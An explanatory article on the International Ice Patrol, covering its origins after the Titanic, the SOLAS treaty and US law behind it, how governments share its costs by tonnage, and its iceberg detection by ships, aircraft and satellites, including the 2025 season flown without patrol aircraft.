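# The International Ice Patrol: how states share the cost of watching for icebergs

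## The iceberg hazard and the start of the patrol

The International Ice Patrol is a unit of the United States Coast Guard that tracks icebergs in the North Atlantic and warns ships of them. It works around the Grand Banks, a stretch of shallow sea southeast of Newfoundland, where icebergs reach the shipping routes between Europe and North America in most springs. It began after the liner Titanic struck an iceberg and sank in April 1912, killing more than 1,500 people. The United States runs the patrol, and other countries with ships in the area repay part of the cost, each in proportion to the tonnage it sends through. The arrangement is based on the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a treaty that governments first signed in 1914 and have replaced several times since.

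### From Greenland to the shipping lanes

An iceberg is a piece of a glacier that has broken off, so it is made of fresh water, unlike sea ice, which is frozen seawater. Most of the icebergs that reach the Grand Banks calve, or break away, from glaciers that end in the ocean on the west coast of Greenland. Currents then carry them south through Baffin Bay and the Labrador Sea. The journey takes several years, according to the International Ice Patrol's report on the 2025 season.

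The number of icebergs that survive the trip depends a good deal on sea ice. Sea ice around an iceberg damps the waves, which slows melting, and keeps the iceberg out of shallow coastal water, where it would run aground and melt quickly. Winters with extensive sea ice therefore tend to send more icebergs south. Wind also affects survival. Offshore winds along Labrador push icebergs towards the shipping lanes, but also into the open ocean, where they break down faster. Onshore winds hold them near the coast, where calmer water and coastal ice preserve them. The patrol's scientists link these wind patterns to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a recurring shift in air pressure between the Greenland region and the middle of the Atlantic, but say the relationship is still under study.

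Fog is frequent where the icebergs arrive because the cold Labrador Current meets the warm Gulf Stream there. According to the International Ice Patrol's *2018 Annual Report*, the fog hampers both ships and the people searching for ice. Only about an eighth of an iceberg shows above the surface. The shipping news site gCaptain describes the Grand Banks as the only place in the world where icebergs endanger a major shipping route, which is why no comparable patrol exists elsewhere.

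### How much the hazard varies

The patrol measures the severity of each year by estimating how many icebergs drift south of latitude 48° North. This line runs close to St. John's, Newfoundland, and marks the usual northern boundary of the transatlantic lanes. The patrol's year runs from October to September, and icebergs typically cross the line between February and August. Since 2018 the patrol has sorted years into four classes by iceberg count: light (up to 230), moderate (231 to 1,036), severe (1,037 to 1,398) and extreme (above 1,398).

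Recent years have fallen almost everywhere on that scale. The International Ice Patrol counted 385 icebergs in 2023. In 2024 it counted 22, of which 18 crossed in April. Denton (2025), in *2024 North Atlantic Iceberg Summary*, compares the 2024 count with a mean of 715 a year since 1983. In 2025 the patrol counted 250 and classed the year as moderate by a margin of twenty icebergs. Earlier counts varied even more, with 11 icebergs in 2005 (Hicks, *Report of the International Ice Patrol in the North Atlantic*) and more than 1,500 in 2014 (gCaptain, *International Ice Patrol Kicks Off Annual North Atlantic Season*), which would be classed as extreme today. A few very heavy years pull the mean well above the count in a typical year, so it is a poor guide to individual years.

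An early indication for 2026 comes from a meteorologist at the Canadian Ice Service, the Canadian government's ice-monitoring body, who told reporters in May that satellites showed nearly 520 icebergs off eastern Newfoundland and southern Labrador, compared with about 426 a year earlier and an average of about 274 (Narcity, *Parade of icebergs brings joy and wonder to N.L*, 2026). This tally covers icebergs afloat on one day, many of them north of the line, so it can't be converted into a count of crossings. The May 2025 tally of about 426, for example, came in a year when the patrol counted 250 crossings. Denton's summary of the 2024 season came out in January 2025, so on the same timetable the patrol's own figure for 2026 would appear early in 2027.

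The 48°N count is an estimate that combines sightings with a computer model of how known icebergs have drifted and melted. It covers only icebergs at least 15 metres long at the waterline, so it leaves out smaller pieces that can still damage a ship. The record goes back to 1900, but the International Ice Patrol (2020) warns that search methods have changed greatly since then. Observers relied on ships alone until 1945, then also used aircraft, with advanced airborne radar from 1983 and satellites from 2017. Better detection may explain part of the upward trend. The 2025 figure is also uncertain. The patrol had no aircraft of its own that season and struggled to pick out icebergs shorter than 20 metres, which would lower the count. It also kept known icebergs on its plot for longer, to be sure that they had melted, which could raise it.

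The count also does not measure how far south the icebergs drifted. The Titanic sank at about 41°44′ North, some 375 nautical miles south of the line.

### Why fixed lanes were not enough

Shipping companies had tried to reduce the danger by setting their ships' routes in advance. Matthew Fontaine Maury, an American naval officer and oceanographer, proposed one-way "steam lanes" across the Atlantic in 1855, the year after two steamers, the Arctic and the Vesta, collided in fog off Newfoundland. In 1898 the five principal transatlantic steamship companies adopted such a system at the urging of the US Navy's Hydrographic Office, which made charts and sailing directions. The international lawyer Khan (2017), in *The International Ice Patrol*, notes that the 1898 agreement was private and voluntary, and that even in 1960 only 25 companies took part.

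Fuller membership would not have solved the main problem, which was that ice drifted across fixed lanes. The Cunard Line had used different tracks for different seasons since 1875, and companies did shift their lanes when ice was reported. But a crossing took days, so a ship could leave Europe on a course free of ice and find, near the Grand Banks, that icebergs had since drifted across it. The amount of ice also varied from year to year, and a lane far enough south to be safe in the heaviest years would have sent ships on an unnecessary detour in the light ones.

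After the Titanic sank, the companies moved their lanes south under pressure from the Hydrographic Office. Owners objected in principle to leaving the shorter track unless ice was lying in it, since every extra mile took time and coal. Khan thinks the delay was small, about two hours for a ship of the Titanic's speed. Pritchett's *Economic Value of the International Ice Patrol*, a study for the Coast Guard, gives a much larger figure for modern ships. A detour around the iceberg area can add up to 340 nautical miles to a voyage from northern Europe to New York, or 17 hours at 20 knots. Pritchett's number is an upper bound and Khan's is a rough estimate for the liners of 1912, so the actual delay must have varied with the ice and the voyage.

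A patrol appealed to the companies because it could spare their ships most of that detour. Pritchett argues that a captain who does not know where the ice is, and who wants to be safe, has to steer around the farthest point that icebergs have reached at that time of year in the past, while a captain with a current report need only steer around the ice that is there. On 15 July 1996, the second route from northern Europe to New York was 332 nautical miles shorter. That date favours the argument because the ice had already retreated; two weeks earlier the difference was 160 miles. Pritchett also assumes a very cautious captain, and one willing to run more risk would lose less time without the patrol. Still, a current report shortens the safe route in any year when the ice lies short of its historical limit, as it usually does.

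There was a plainer attraction as well. The first patrol cost the companies nothing, and Khan reports that they approved of it unanimously.

### The patrols of 1912 and 1913

In the weeks after the disaster, the US Navy improvised the first patrol, sending two cruisers, the Chester and the Birmingham, to search for ice near the Grand Banks and warn passing ships by radio. Khan finds no sign that Congress or the Canadian authorities were involved in the decision. According to Johnson (2026), in *Coast Guard’s International Ice Patrol*, the Navy could not spare warships in 1913, so the Revenue Cutter Service took over and sent the cutters Miami and Seneca. That service, which mainly enforced customs law at sea, merged with the Life-Saving Service in 1915 to form the Coast Guard, which has been responsible for the patrol since.

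Britain ran its own patrol in 1913 with a steam trawler, the Scotia. The Board of Trade, the government department responsible for merchant shipping, shared the cost with the British companies that ran transatlantic lines. The companies' payment is better evidence of how much they valued a patrol than their welcome for the American cruisers, whose service was free to them. The British and American crews shared information on the position and drift of the ice, and the Hydrographic Office cabled reports to foreign institutions that asked for them, including the German naval observatory, the Deutsche Seewarte.

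The captains of the two American cutters had orders to give ice information at any time to any ship they could reach. Economists would call an iceberg warning a public good, which is a benefit that one user does not use up for others and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. Many liners can use the same iceberg position. A patrol ship that broadcasts a warning cannot easily keep it from a vessel whose owners have contributed nothing, and few people would want it to when there are passengers on board.

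Public goods are hard to fund because users can benefit without paying. In 1913, a German liner could avoid ice that the Scotia had reported, though the Board of Trade and the British lines paid for the Scotia's patrol. A state whose ships benefit from a service while it pays no share is a free rider. Every shipping state has some reason to become one, because its own contribution makes little difference to whether the warnings go out. If enough states act on this reasoning, the service either shrinks or is left to the governments that most want to keep it. In 1913 those were the American and British governments, and Khan judges that the heavy cost of their patrols made the arrangement temporary from the start.

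### The 1914 convention

An international conference on safety at sea opened in London in November 1913 to decide, among other matters, who should patrol the ice and who should pay. The delegates had limited room to regulate the ships themselves, because a ship on the high seas is subject to the law of its flag state, the country that registers it. The Titanic was registered in Britain, so the US Senate could investigate the sinking once the survivors had landed in New York, but no American official could have ordered the ship to slow down or take a more southerly track. Governments guarded this principle closely, along with the captain's traditional freedom to choose a course. So the conference left the choice of lanes to the shipping companies and required them only to publicly announce their regular routes.

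A patrol avoided this problem because it told captains where the ice was and left the decision to them. This probably helps to explain why delegates who were unwilling to deal with routing could agree on a patrol. They signed the convention on 20 January 1914. Although it never entered into force, the United States took on running the patrol for the other signatories, who agreed to share the cost roughly in line with their benefit.

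The present measure of that benefit is gross tonnage, which expresses a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight. The Titanic measured 46,328 gross register tons, an older unit equal to 100 cubic feet, so she enclosed about 4.6 million cubic feet. A container ship has the same gross tonnage whether it is full or empty. The bill depends on the ship's flag, not its owner. If a Greek company registers a tanker in Panama, the tanker's voyages past the Grand Banks add to Panama's share.

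### How sightings, warnings and money move

Satellites, aircraft and passing ships now supply the sightings. Staff at the patrol's operations centre in Suitland, Maryland, feed them into a computer model that estimates where each iceberg has drifted and how much of it has melted. They use the results to draw the iceberg limit, a line around the area where icebergs are known or estimated to be. During the season they send it out every day as a chart and a text bulletin. Outside the season, when icebergs mostly affect Canadian coastal waters, the Canadian Ice Service takes main responsibility. A captain bound for New York plots a course outside the limit and can report any iceberg seen on the way, and the patrol uses these reports in its later estimates.

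The United States, as the managing government, runs the patrol on behalf of the others and pays for its operation. The State Department then bills the contributing governments, those that have agreed to pay, according to the tonnage each sends through the area during the ice season, which SOLAS sets at 15 February to 1 July. The U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol* page lists seventeen contributing governments as of 2007, including the United States. The State Department bills only governments, not shipping companies such as those that helped to pay for the Scotia.

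## What the treaties require, and of whom

Every party to SOLAS, which the treaty calls a contracting government, promises that the ice patrol will continue. The United States also promises to manage it, and the contributing governments promise to pay a share of the cost. Khan gives 162 parties in September 2016, whose flags covered more than 99 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, but only seventeen contributing governments.

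### The failed convention of 1914

In 1914 the signatories invited the United States to manage the ice patrol, the study of ice conditions, and the destruction of derelicts (abandoned ships left drifting). They also fixed each country's share of the cost, including 30 percent for Britain. Governments had until 31 December 1914 to ratify the convention. War broke out in Europe that summer, and only five ratified in time: Britain on 30 December, and the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden on the last day. Most of them attached far-reaching reservations.

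Khan points out that, as worded, the convention should still have bound those five to one another, but it seems that nobody treated it that way. Doing so would have made little sense for the ice patrol, because the five were to pay only 39 percent of the cost between them, and the United States, which was supposed to carry out the patrol, was not among them.

Countries still put much of the rest of the convention into practice. Britain, France, the United States and the Scandinavian countries all passed regulations to apply it, and the US Seamen's Act of 1915 included requirements for lifeboats. A country can require lifeboats on its own ships without other countries' cooperation, but it can share the cost of a patrol only if others agree to pay. The failure to ratify therefore probably did the most harm to the cost-sharing provisions.

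The United States ran the patrol anyway in 1915 and 1916. In February 1916 the Coast Guard told the captain of the cutter Seneca that the maritime nations had "intrusted the management" of the service to the United States, and that the country's record for efficiency depended on his doing it well. No treaty in force had given the United States this responsibility, but the other governments had agreed to the arrangement in London, and American officials evidently considered that enough.

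The patrol had no binding treaty to support it when the United States entered the war. The Coast Guard came under the Navy, and nobody patrolled for ice in 1917 or 1918. Even a binding treaty might not have kept the cutters on the Grand Banks in wartime. The patrol resumed in 1919, still without a treaty.

### From 1929 to the present text

Governments adopted new versions of SOLAS in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974, all of which provided for the ice patrol. The 1974 convention remains in force, with many amendments. Its parties "undertake to continue an ice patrol", a promise that also appears in the laws of countries far from Newfoundland. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (acts.co.za), for example, includes it in a schedule.

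The basic arrangement is the same as in 1914, with one state managing the patrol and others helping to pay. But the terms have changed more than Khan suggests when he calls the present legal framework virtually identical to that of 1914. Shares based on tonnage have replaced the fixed percentages, and the ice patrol regulation no longer covers derelicts. In 2002 a rewritten Chapter V, the part of SOLAS on safety of navigation, introduced a new duty for ships and a long notice period for the two governments that provide the service.

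### Regulation 6 as it stands

The current terms are in Regulation 6 of Chapter V, which *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out in full. From 15 February to 1 July each year, the patrol must guard the southeastern, southern and southwestern limits of the iceberg region near the Grand Banks, which face the transatlantic lanes. Its purpose is to tell passing ships how far the danger extends, to study the ice, and to help ships and crews in trouble within reach of its ships and aircraft. During the rest of the year, governments need only keep observing the ice "as advisable".

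Icebergs typically keep reaching the lanes until August, according to the International Ice Patrol, so a normal season outlasts the compulsory period by several weeks. The patrol covers those weeks anyway. Since about 2010 it has also systematically monitored icebergs north of latitude 52° North, well inside the iceberg limits it has to guard.

Regulation 6 sets no standard of performance. It does not specify how often to search, how small an iceberg the patrol must be able to find, or whether to use ships, aircraft or satellites. This has been useful for a service that began with two cutters, because the managing government can change its methods without a treaty amendment, but it can also do the job less well without clearly breaking a rule.

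The regulation allows ships and aircraft on ice patrol to carry out other duties only if these do not interfere with the main purpose or increase the cost of the service. For example, a Coast Guard aircraft could look for illegal fishing on its way home from an ice flight, but the Coast Guard could not add the extra flying hours to the ice patrol's bill. Without this limit, contributing governments might end up paying for American law enforcement.

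The United States "agrees to continue the overall management" of the service, but either it or Canada may stop providing services after giving 18 months' written notice to every contracting government whose ships benefit. The contracting governments must then decide together whether and how to continue. Eighteen months always includes at least one complete ice season, so other governments would have some time to find a replacement, but the changeover could still fall during an ice season. If the United States gave notice in October 2026, it could stop in April 2028, when icebergs would be crossing the lanes.

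#### The duty of ships

Ships that pass through the guarded region during the ice season must use the patrol's services. This duty came in with the 2002 text; the older wording that the Nippon Foundation reproduces does not include it. It applies to almost every vessel, though Chapter V exempts warships, government ships on non-commercial service and ships that sail only on the Great Lakes. Flag states can relax many of the chapter's equipment rules for fishing vessels and small ships, but Regulation 6 is not on the list of rules they may relax.

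What counts as using the service is less clear. A captain who reads the daily bulletin and then steers inside the iceberg limit has presumably used it, and Regulation 6 does not forbid that choice.

Enforcement depends mainly on flag states. The UK Government's draft *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2027* would require British ships anywhere, and foreign ships in British waters, to comply with the duty. They would also bring any later change to Chapter V into British law automatically.

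The same draft suggests that Regulation 6's wording on the ice patrol has not changed since 2002. It lists thirteen IMO resolutions that have amended Chapter V since the rewriting, yet still cites the first paragraph of Regulation 6 as the source of the ships' duty. The latest amendments concern other subjects, according to two organisations that inspect and certify ships. ABS's *News Brief* (2025) reports changes to the rules on transferring pilots between vessels, and Bureau Veritas' *NCSR 13 Summary Report* (2026) describes a draft change on ship tracking that should take effect in 2032.

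### The patrol in American law

Congress gave the patrol its own statute in June 1936, now sections 80301 to 80303 of Title 46 of the U.S. Code. Section 80301 allows the president to make agreements with other maritime countries for an ice patrol, and to include terms under which they pay a proportionate share of the cost. Since 2017 their payments have gone into the Coast Guard's general appropriation for operations and support, and the section does not reserve the money for the patrol.

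Section 80302 orders the Coast Guard to carry out the international commitment. Unless the agreements provide otherwise, it must guard the same limits as in SOLAS throughout the ice season and inform passing ships by radio and other means. The law goes further than the treaty in some respects. The patrol must warn any ship that it knows to be approaching a dangerous area and recommend a safe route, and the Coast Guard must still remove derelicts. The Commandant, who heads the Coast Guard, must assign the "necessary aircraft, material, and personnel" and publish an annual report, with a copy for each interested foreign government.

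The statute may also make the patrol harder to end than SOLAS does. A president could give 18 months' notice under the treaty and still be required by American law to run a patrol every season. Congress would then have to change the law, although a government lawyer might argue that the right to stop under SOLAS already counts as an agreement that provides otherwise.

The United States has little power over foreign ships that take risks. The patrol must record the name of any ship it finds off the recognised routes or in waters endangered by ice on the way to or from a North American port, and must pass the details to the ship's government if asked. American captains face stricter rules under section 80303, which requires them to proceed at moderate speed or steer well clear when ice is reported on or near their course. A captain who does neither faces a civil penalty of up to $500, the same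 as in 1936, which Khan reasonably considers a weak deterrent. A further section, which took effect in 2017, restricts the patrol's data to American ships and those of countries that have paid.

### Canada's part

Under Regulation 6, only the United States agrees to manage the patrol, but Canada must also give notice before it stops providing services. The shared bill includes Canada's costs, and Canada helps pay it as a contributing government.

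The two countries coordinate the practical work through the North American Ice Service, which combines their ice information. They issue one daily iceberg analysis, so a captain does not have to reconcile an American chart with a Canadian one. The Canadian Ice Service takes the lead from October to December. During those months the International Ice Patrol still accepts sightings and passes them on to the Canadians, but it spends more of its time researching currents and ways to find icebergs.

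In the 1990s the Coast Guard considered giving Canada a much larger role. Armacost (1995), in *Evaluation of Canadian and National Ice Center Management and Surveillance Proposals*, found that making Canada the managing government would require amending SOLAS. Moving the patrol to the National Ice Center, another American body, would require changing only US law, because the United States would remain the managing government.

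Armacost also described a way to use Canadian staff without changing the treaty. SOLAS specifies which government is responsible for the patrol but leaves that government considerable freedom over who does the work, so the United States could keep its legal role and hire Canada to run the patrol. The Canadian ice service's proposal put the cost of day-to-day management at $859,000 a year, excluding search flights. Those flights would have had to meet the Coast Guard's standards, which included finding and identifying 95 percent of icebergs between 15 and 60 metres long. Armacost could not tell from the proposal whether they would. He also thought Canada unlikely to accept full responsibility without a strong guarantee of repayment, since its departments were under pressure to cut their budgets.

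### What say the paying governments have

Under the 2002 rules that Khan quotes, the United States must send each contributing government a yearly statement of what the two operating countries spent and of that government's average percentage share over three years. It must also publish accounts that show the costs and the tonnage using the service over the same period. A contributing government has three months after receiving the statement to ask for more detail about the costs.

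These rights let a finance ministry check the bill after the United States has spent the money, but not approve a budget beforehand. Neither Regulation 6 nor the clauses that Khan quotes give contributing governments a vote on spending, staffing or search methods. A government that dislikes how the United States runs the patrol can complain through diplomatic channels or use its right to reduce or end its contribution, though withholding money would also hurt the other contributors.

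Contributing governments once had more formal influence. Under the older wording that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, they could change the ice patrol provisions by common consent. They also had to review the contribution arrangements at least every three years, and the managing government had to start each review. If the United States wished to stop running the patrol, the contributing governments would decide what to do. Regulation 6 now leaves that decision to all contracting governments, including the many that pay nothing, and no longer provides for regular reviews or changes by common consent.

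The contributing governments may have lost less than it seems, because common consent gave each of them a veto, and one reluctant payer could have blocked a reform that all the others wanted. The duty to publish accounts also lets outsiders examine the costs, which the older text did not. Still, public accounts are a poor substitute for the standing review every three years, which gave the payers a regular occasion to bargain with the United States.

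Governments amend SOLAS through IMO, usually by tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless an agreed number of parties object. Chapter V also recognises IMO as the only international body for developing rules on ships' routeing and ship reporting systems, and governments must refer proposals for such systems to it. Regulation 6 gives IMO no comparable task for the ice patrol, and does not require it to approve the patrol's methods, set its budget or check its performance.

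### The American commitment in 2025 and 2026

There is no public sign that the United States has given notice that it will stop running the patrol. A copy of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in March 2026 shows no amendment to the sections on the patrol after January 2021. The U.S. Coast Guard's *International Ice Patrol Home and Iceberg Products* page still describes the patrol's mission as monitoring the iceberg danger and providing warnings.

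The written commitment did not guarantee the usual resources, however. The patrol had no aircraft of its own in 2025 and spent the whole season in what it called a "degraded reconnaissance posture". It continued to publish iceberg limits every day, so the United States probably complied with the wording of Regulation 6, which does not require aircraft. The duty to help ships in trouble applies only within the operating range of the patrol's ships and aircraft, so it meant little in a season when the patrol had neither on station.

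The season is harder to reconcile with American law, which requires the Commandant to assign the aircraft that the patrol needs. The patrol concluded that satellites could not yet fully replace flights, and that it would need aircraft for several more years to draw its limits with confidence. Contributing governments could ask what the reduced service had cost, but Regulation 6 gave them no way to insist on a better one. For the 2026 season, the patrol planned to seek help from the rest of the Coast Guard, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and Canada, using both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

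## How icebergs are found: ships, aircraft and satellites

The patrol could keep publishing iceberg limits without aircraft in 2025 because it has several ways of finding ice. These methods differ in how much sea they cover and how small an iceberg they can detect. They also differ in how well they can show that water is free of ice, which was the main difficulty in 2025.

### Cutters and their lookouts

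The crews of the first cutters found icebergs by eye. A lookout 20 metres above the water can see about nine nautical miles to the horizon, so a cutter steaming at 12 knots on a clear day would search about 2,600 square nautical miles in twelve hours of daylight. Tall icebergs are visible from farther away because their tops rise above the horizon, but small ones are easy to miss even at close range. Growlers, pieces of glacier ice no more than about five metres long, are the hardest to spot because they barely show above the water and look much like breaking waves. In fog, a lookout may see only a few hundred metres.

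One or two ships could not search the whole region, so the cutters concentrated on the southernmost ice, which most endangered ships in the lanes. A cutter would find this ice, follow it as it drifted, and broadcast its position. This gave captains excellent information about one iceberg or a small group, but much less about ice elsewhere. Johnson counts forty cutters on the patrol between 1913 and 1990. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, they became secondary to aircraft after 1960.

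### Aircraft and airborne radar

The Coast Guard added aircraft to the search in 1946, starting with converted bombers flown from Argentia in Newfoundland. It has used versions of the four-engined HC-130 Hercules since 1963. From 1959 it also flew an older transport, the R5D, whose crews tried to destroy icebergs with magnesium and thermite bombs. Johnson reports that the bombs did not work, so the patrol's job remained finding icebergs and warning ships about them.

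An aircraft covers far more sea than a ship, but observers at its windows still need clear air and calm water. Under the patrol's present rules, crews flying without a working search radar space their search lines only 10 nautical miles apart. They prefer at least 50 percent visibility and few or no whitecaps, conditions that are rare around the Grand Banks.

Radar removes much of this problem. It sends out pulses of microwaves and measures the echoes, so it works at night and through fog and cloud. The patrol has used advanced airborne radar since 1983. Its current aircraft carry a radar that covers all directions at once, which lets crews fly lines up to 30 nautical miles apart. At 250 knots, six hours of searching at that spacing would cover about 45,000 square nautical miles, roughly seventeen times the cutter's daily total. The patrol estimates that a visual flight covers 40 percent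 less sea than one with radar, although the spacing of the lines would suggest a loss of two-thirds.

The usual measure of a search is its probability of detection, the chance of finding an iceberg that is there. It depends on the size of the iceberg, the equipment and the conditions. With flight lines 30 miles apart, the patrol estimates this at 95 percent for icebergs between 15 and 60 metres long. The figure does not cover growlers and other pieces shorter than 15 metres. A second flight usually finds less than 95 percent of the icebergs the first one missed, because an iceberg that is low in the water and surrounded by breaking waves is hard to find on both flights.

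A radar echo alone doesn't identify an object, since ships, fishing gear and steep waves can all produce one. Crews therefore compare radar echoes with signals from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponders on which larger ships broadcast their identity and position. If a target has no AIS signal, crews can use a second radar technique that builds an image from the target's motion in the waves, which often shows whether it is a ship or an iceberg. They also have a camera that works in visible and infrared light.

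Observers at the aircraft windows are still useful. Of the icebergs that its crews found in the 2024 season, the U.S. Coast Guard recorded 70 percent as visual sightings alone and only 1 percent as radar detections alone. The radar did not necessarily miss the icebergs recorded only by sight, because crews watch the sea near the aircraft by eye and use the radar for water farther away. When they pass many icebergs in quick succession, they also have no time to match each one with a radar echo.

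### Satellites

Most satellite searching also relies on radar. A synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes collected as the satellite moves along its orbit, producing a much sharper image than an antenna of the same size could otherwise make. Like airborne radar, it works in darkness and through cloud. The patrol also uses Sentinel-2, a European satellite system that takes ordinary optical images. Analysts find these much easier to interpret, but cloud over the Grand Banks makes many of them useless.

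The main advantage of satellites is that they can survey large areas. In December 2024, the patrol used 32 radar images taken over five days to survey the coasts of Labrador and Baffin Island between 55° and 70° North, a span of 900 nautical miles. Analysts found 295 icebergs, 77 percent of them in sea ice that would protect them as they drifted south. Such surveys give an early idea of the coming season, although the patrol has found only a weak correlation between December counts and the number of icebergs that later reach the shipping lanes.

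A satellite can image a wide area at coarse resolution or a narrow area at fine resolution. Resolution is the size of the smallest detail that an image shows. In an image with pixels 50 metres wide, an iceberg 20 metres across fills less than a sixth of a pixel, and its echo is easily lost among those from the waves. Finer images would show it, but covering the same sea would take many more of them.

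The patrol deals with this by dividing its area at latitude 52° North. To the north, where icebergs are larger and often sit in slow-moving sea ice, analysts use wide, coarse images. To the south, icebergs have lost much of their ice to waves and warmer water, so analysts need finer images. The south also has more ships and fishing gear that could be mistaken for icebergs. The southern area, which matters most to transatlantic shipping, is therefore harder to search by satellite.

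Software from C-CORE, a Canadian company that also monitors icebergs for the oil and gas industry, marks possible icebergs in each image. There can be hundreds, and an analyst checks their size, shape and position against AIS signals to decide which are real. Mistaking a fishing boat for an iceberg may send ships on an unnecessary detour, but missing an iceberg is more dangerous because it may leave the iceberg outside the published limit, where captains expect open water. When analysts cannot identify a target outside the limit, they therefore treat it as an iceberg until a later search proves otherwise.

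There is less evidence on how well satellites detect icebergs than on how well aircraft do. Johnson mentions a 2011 comparison in which satellite images were nearly 75 percent accurate when checked against observations on the scene. That figure may count false positives as well as missed icebergs, so it is not directly comparable with the 95 percent for aircraft. Satellites have also improved since then. The patrol adopted them as a secondary method in 2016, and by 2022 they supplied 90 percent of its detections.

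Aircraft are more important than their share of reports suggests. In 2024, patrol flights accounted for only 2 percent of all iceberg reports and 8 percent of the icebergs that staff entered in the computer model, but 15 percent of the limit-setting icebergs, the few on the outer edge that determine where the limit runs. A single sighting at the southern edge is more useful to a captain bound for New York than a satellite image of a hundred large icebergs off Labrador.

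### Reports from ships and commercial aircraft

Under Regulation 31 of SOLAS Chapter V, the master of any ship that meets dangerous ice must tell nearby ships and the competent authorities by all available means. The message should give the kind of ice, its position, and the date and time. The treaty does not define how large or close ice must be to count as dangerous, and a master who fails to report ice is unlikely to be caught.

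The patrol describes the reports it receives as voluntary, and encourages them with an annual award named after the Carpathia, the liner that rescued 705 survivors of the Titanic. The Canadian Coast Guard ship Amundsen won it in 2024 with sixteen reports. Reports from other ships were scarce that year. In the U.S. Coast Guard's breakdown by source, ship reports accounted for only four of the 8,139 icebergs and other targets that staff entered in the model, while Canadian government sources, mainly coast guard vessels, accounted for 73. Ships reported so few partly because there was little ice that season. Captains who follow the patrol's advice also stay away from most icebergs, so they have few to report.

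Ships can still correct serious mistakes in the published iceberg limit. On 14 March 2024, the Canadian Coast Guard warned of an iceberg outside the limit, and a commercial flight later confirmed it. On 18 February 2025, a Canadian Coast Guard crew saw another off Newfoundland, and the patrol extended the limit the same day. Reports of no ice are also useful, because someone on a ship's bridge can often be more certain that an area is clear than an analyst looking at a radar image.

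Commercial flights supply many more sightings. PAL Aerospace, a Canadian company, flies ice patrols for the Canadian Ice Service and for oil companies with rigs off Newfoundland, and also reports icebergs that its crews notice during other work. In 2025, 91 percent of the PAL flights that reported icebergs had another main purpose. These sightings cost the patrol little, but the aircraft go where their customers need them, which may not be where the iceberg limit is most uncertain. A flight may also cover only part of the area where an iceberg could be, so the patrol does not usually treat an ordinary commercial flight that sees no iceberg as proof that the iceberg has gone.

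### From five deployments in 2024 to none in 2025

The aircraft shortage began before 2025. The patrol had 500 flight hours available for the 2024 season and planned twelve deployments, each lasting up to about nine days. It completed five and used 168.6 hours. The U.S. Coast Guard cancelled the first deployment to save money for the busier months, two more because it needed the aircraft for migrant operations, and another because it needed the aircraft to deliver parts to a stranded cutter. There was little ice, so the patrol ended its flying season in June and did not need the last three deployments.

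Crews spent 72.5 hours flying between bases and another 49.6 hours getting to and from the search area during patrols. That left about 46 hours for searching, just over a quarter of the total flying time. Bad weather stopped patrols on five of the forty days crews were deployed, mostly at St. John's, where fog and low cloud are common.

On 3 March, a nine-hour flight along the southern limit found no icebergs, so the patrol pulled the limit back a long way. A deployment in April reduced it by 250 nautical miles. Over the season, staff removed 234 icebergs and other targets from the model because patrol aircraft had searched their predicted positions and found nothing. Finding an empty stretch of sea can be as valuable to shipping as finding an iceberg, because captains can then take a shorter route.

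For 2025 the patrol again had 500 hours and planned eleven deployments between February and August, but it flew none of them. The International Ice Patrol attributes this to a lack of available aircraft and does not say what the Coast Guard used the aircraft for instead.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments planned | 12 | 11 |
| Deployments flown | 5 | 0 |
| Flight hours used, out of 500 | 168.6 | 0 |
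| Satellite images analysed by patrol staff | 616 | 1,104 |
| Limit-setting icebergs found by satellite | about 60% | 85% |
| Growlers recorded from satellite images | 0 | 0 |
| Growlers recorded from aircraft, including commercial flights | 31 | 17 |
| Model entries removed after flights found no ice | 245 | 7 |

#### Searching by satellite alone

The patrol responded by analysing 79 percent more satellite images than in 2024. The RADARSAT Constellation Mission, a set of Canadian radar satellites, became its main source, and the European Sentinel-1 satellites were nearly as important. One of the two Sentinel-1 satellites had failed in December 2021, which halved the number of passes over the area, and its replacement did not reach orbit until December 2024.

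The patrol also gained access to RADARSAT-2, an older Canadian satellite with finer resolution, but had to order its images up to 30 days ahead. Analysts can't predict a month in advance where the southernmost iceberg will be, so the images were of little help near the iceberg limit. ICEYE, a commercial group of radar satellites, didn't solve the problem either, because analysts had trouble telling icebergs from sea ice in its images.

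Satellites worked well in the north, where analysts could find large icebergs and follow them south. Once icebergs shrank below about 20 metres in length, they became hard to find in the available images, and there were too few high-resolution images to search for them systematically. Consistent with this, satellites added no growlers to the database in either year, while aircraft added some in both. An aircraft might have found more in 2025, so that year's lower total is not evidence that there were fewer growlers.

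Confirming that an iceberg has melted is even harder than finding it. When analysts see nothing in a radar image, the iceberg may have melted, or it may have become too small to show up. They also have to search a wide area, because the iceberg's position becomes less certain each day after the last sighting. To rule it out, they need a detailed image of the whole area, taken when the water is calm and, for an optical image, when there is little cloud. The patrol therefore rarely removes an iceberg from its list based on a satellite image.

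Canada helped to fill this gap. The Canadian Ice Service paid for 28 PAL flights during the year, and on ten of them the crews followed the patrol's search plans. The patrol relied on these flights to remove seven icebergs from the model. In 2024, flights had led to 245 removals, eleven of them from two similar Canadian-funded flights. The arrangement was therefore useful but fell far short of replacing the patrol's own aircraft.

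#### Wider margins

Because the patrol was less certain where the ice was, it added a larger buffer around known icebergs and waited longer to remove them from its computer model. Staff can normally remove an iceberg once the model estimates that conditions have been severe enough to melt it 1.25 or 1.5 times over, depending on how close the iceberg is to the limit. In 2025 they waited until the estimate was more than twice the melting needed.

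On 2 May 2025, the iceberg limit reached 864 nautical miles east and 414 miles south of St. John's. Its southern tip was about 64 miles south of the latitude where the Titanic sank. In 2024, the limit reached no farther than 356 miles east and 317 miles south. More ice drifted south in 2025, which explains part of the difference, but the patrol acknowledges that its precautions may have pushed the limit farther out than necessary. If so, the lack of aircraft led ships to take longer detours.

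These precautions protected captains against icebergs that the patrol already knew about. They did less against undetected icebergs, which have no buffer around them. The patrol accepts that its shortage of detailed images made it more likely that a ship would meet an undetected iceberg. The February sighting was the only iceberg it recorded outside the limit in 2025, the same number as in 2024. This is only partly reassuring, because a wider limit leaves fewer icebergs outside it, and with no patrol aircraft in the area, there were fewer people to notice them.

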